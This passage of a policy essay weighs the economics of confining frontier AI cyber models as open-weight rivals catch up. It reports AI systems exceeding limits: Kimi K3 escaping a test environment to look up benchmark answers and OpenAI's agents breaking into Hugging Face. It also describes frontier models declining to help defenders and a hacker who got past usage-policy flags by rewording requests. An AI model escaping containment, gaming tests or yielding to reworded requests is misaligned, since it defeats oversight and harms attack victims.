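The last route is to get more out of a weaker model by surrounding it with software that gives it tools, keeps notes, divides long jobs into parts and checks the results. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American defence consultancy Booz Allen, argues that tests of a model alone substantially understate the risk, because attackers use the whole system. Booz Allen has an interest in this conclusion because it sells cyber services, but the point seems sound. Security researchers are also getting better at using open-weight models well behind the frontier to find security flaws.

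Using more computation to make repeated attempts can help in a similar way. If a model succeeds in 10% of attempts and its user can recognise a success, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Cheap models make this affordable. At the costs AISI measured, V4-Pro could make about 45 attempts for the price of one by Opus 4.5.

The arithmetic doesn't apply when the model lacks a necessary skill, because it will then fail every time. GLM-5.2 was about as efficient as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the simulated attack and then stalled. AISI also found that raising every model's token limit twentyfold didn't change which closed models each open-weight model matched on short tasks. Better software and more computation help closed models too, so they don't necessarily shorten the lag. But they lower the level of ability a model needs to be dangerous,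 and that level should matter more to defenders than which model is ahead.

### What another month costs the developer

A developer also needs a reason to keep its boundary while others catch up. In a simple model, it keeps the boundary for another month if

*s* × Δ*p* × *L* > *R*

Here *L* is the loss from a disaster, such as a major cyberattack, and Δ*p* is how much another month of confinement reduces its probability. *s* is the developer's share of the loss, and *R* is the revenue the developer forgoes that month.

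Suppose the loss would be $100 billion, waiting a month lowers its probability by one percentage point, and the developer would bear 10% of it through lawsuits and lost customers. Waiting a month would then save society $1 billion in expected losses, but only $100 million of that would go to the developer. If general release would bring in $500 million a month, the developer would make more money by releasing the model than by waiting.

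These numbers are illustrative, and society's net gain is the $1 billion minus what customers lose by going without the model. If they lose more than $1 billion a month, early release is better for society too.

A rival's release makes waiting less attractive. It reduces Δ*p*, because an attacker who can't use the confined model can use the rival's. It also raises *R*, because customers who would have waited can now buy from the rival. The table shows how much this could matter, again with invented numbers and a loss of $100 billion.

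| Situation | *s* | Δ*p* (points) | Value of waiting to the developer | Revenue forgone | Loss avoided for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No comparable rival | 10% | 1 | $100 million | $500 million | $1 billion |
| Closed rival with some safeguards | 10% | 0.5 | $50 million | $700 million | $500 million |
| Comparable open-weight model | 10% | 0.1 | $10 million | $700 million | $100 million |
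| Strict liability, no rival | 60% | 1 | $600 million | $500 million | $1 billion |
| Law delays every developer | 10% | 1 | $100 million | $200 million | $1 billion |

In the third case, the developer still has almost the same dangerous model, but society gains only a tenth as much from confining it. A developer that gives up its boundary at that point may be acting reasonably. But each developer can make this argument about the others, and some may release early because they expect a rival to do so.

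### How well this fits what developers did

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for nine weeks, which doesn't fit the first row of the table. It probably gave up much less than the full revenue of a general release, because it was still selling its older models and may have been short of computing power. It may also have expected a disaster to cost it far more than 10% of the damage, or have cared about the damage to others.

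The model does account for Anthropic's later change in the kind of boundary. Fable's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. If those interventions cost the developer 5% of $500 million a month, it would lose $25 million, well below the $100 million that confinement is worth to it in the first case. So far, as the model predicts, boundaries that preserve most of the revenue have lasted longer than those that exclude most customers.

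Moonshot also chose a boundary that kept its model competitive. Constantin reports that the company left material about cyberattacks out of K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the model, which still came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test. By Moonshot's own measurement, the omission lowered the model's score on the exploitation test from 90.5% to 81%. One would expect a modest drop like this, since hacking and programming need such similar skills. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so attackers could download that instead.

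Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. A two-week delay costs little revenue, particularly if customers can pay for a hosted version in the meantime, but it is too short to fix much software.

The price of Mythos fell by about two thirds between April and the autumn, which suggests that a developer's lead loses its value quickly. Cheaper computing may explain part of the fall, but competition probably does too. If a lead lasts four months, a two-month delay takes up half the period in which the developer can charge the most. Confinement is also most useful during that period, because nobody else can offer the same capability.

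American developers clearly have commercial reasons to worry about open-weight models, though their chief executives can sincerely fear misuse as well. An observer quoted in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) goes too far in arguing that these executives would have little reason to lobby against such models if sales were not at risk. The commercial motive is still a good reason to check a developer's safety claims about its competitors independently. Commercial pressure may grow when a developer sells shares to the public, because its executives then have to explain weak revenue every quarter.

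### What liability and law could change

Liability works by raising *s*. In the first case, waiting would pay off only if the developer bore at least half of the loss. Existing penalties are far too small for that. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million, or 0.2% of the monthly revenue in the example.

Large damages would have more effect, but they have limits. A company can't pay more than it owns, so most of the losses from the largest disasters would always fall on others. Compulsory insurance could help with this, if insurers were willing to cover such losses. A victim would also have to show which model the attacker used, and the developer could reply that the attacker would have managed just as well with a rival's. That reply becomes more plausible as the capability spreads, so liability weakens along with the boundary.

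A law that delays every developer keeps Δ*p* high, because attackers have no substitute, and lowers *R*, because customers can't leave for a competitor. In the last row of the table, waiting still costs the developer $100 million more than it gains, so it would not wait voluntarily. But the cost is a quarter of what it would be if the developer waited alone. This may be one reason Anthropic's chief executive asks for limits on the whole industry.

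American law does not bind foreign developers such as Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models, but an American ban would not remove the weights from servers in other countries. A national delay could remain fully effective at most until foreign developers caught up.

### Whether restriction is moot

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Tom Uren (2026) calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to prepare, mainly by improving security in government and business, for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk.

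Uren's best example is a lone hacker, apparently not very skilled, who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He claimed to have permission for the attacks. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged ten violations of their usage policies, and he got around each flag by rewording the request. Uren argues that a model can't distinguish an authorised test from a crime without more information about the user.

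That is a strong argument against relying on filters, but it also supports vetted access, because vetting is a way to learn more about the user. The hacker used two widely available models, so his success is weak evidence about whether having to apply for access would have stopped him. His case also shows that straightforward attacks don't require a frontier model. Confining the newest model can only prevent the additional harm it makes possible.

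Restriction can also hurt defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2 because American frontier models declined to help. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He says hospitals can't change their tactics in a week the way ransomware gangs can.

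Lambert makes a more moderate case against restriction. In early October he wrote that an accidental open release of Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. He expected more attacks but no fundamental change, and noted that little had visibly gone wrong in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. Later in October, software makers and researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began calling the month "Black October", and reports of hacking also rose. Lambert still mostly holds his view but says he is nervous about it.

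Neither observation settles the question. A surge in disclosures may reflect defenders' work as much as attackers'. Before GLM-5.3's release, defenders had spent almost five months using Mythos-class models to fix software, so the quiet month after it doesn't show that an open release in April would have been equally harmless. The quiet may even be a sign that the restriction worked.

### What a few months are worth

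AISI calls the lag a "preparation time" for defenders. This is compatible with Uren's claim that the capability will spread anyway, because delay can be useful even when prevention is impossible. The lag was also fairly long compared with what defenders need. The ideal head start, which a game-theoretic model estimates at about 168 days, would have run from 7 April to 22 September, and no open-weight model matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests until November.

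Defenders benefit from this time only if their fixes reach users, because everyone who has not installed a published fix remains exposed. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 study Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model produced working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Anthropic ran a similar test with Mythos Preview, which built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. The setups differ too much to rank the two models, but the comparison suggests that a skill Anthropic had confined in April was available in an open-weight model by October, at a price a small criminal group could afford. Lambert notes that finding an exploit is only one part of an attack, since the attacker must also lure people to a malicious website.

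Mozilla can shorten the time between publishing a fix and shipping it, but a hospital with old equipment may need months to install an update, and some devices never receive one. A wave of new patches could leave such organisations at greater risk once open-weight models can exploit the flaws those patches reveal. The head start therefore helps fast defenders most, and governments could make it more useful by paying for patches to be installed as well as for flaws to be found.

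Restricting a model with a clear lead for several months seems worthwhile, provided that defenders get access and use it. Once an equivalent is freely available, the restriction becomes hard to justify because it mostly inconveniences defenders who obey the rules.

### Hazards that do not depend on rivals

This reasoning applies only to misuse, because an attacker can choose among models. A rival's release doesn't make a developer's own system any less prone to accidents. For example, Cruise's failures gave California no reason to let Waymo's cars drive anywhere.

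The same is true of systems that work against their operators. According to Constantin, Kimi K3 escaped a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. Anyone who downloads such a model has to contain their own copy, however many other copies exist. If 1,000 operators each had an independent 0.1% chance of a serious escape in a given year, the chance of at least one that year would be about 63%. As a capability spreads, this kind of confinement becomes more necessary and harder to achieve everywhere.

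In the decision model, a rival's release leaves Δ*p* unchanged for these hazards but still raises *R*, so confinement becomes more expensive but remains just as effective. The developer often bears a large share of the loss from ordinary accidents, since its own customers are hurt and can stop buying. Its share of the loss from a catastrophic loss of control would be tiny, because the damage could far exceed everything the company owns. Market incentives to maintain the boundary are therefore weakest for catastrophic loss of control, even though the boundary would still work.
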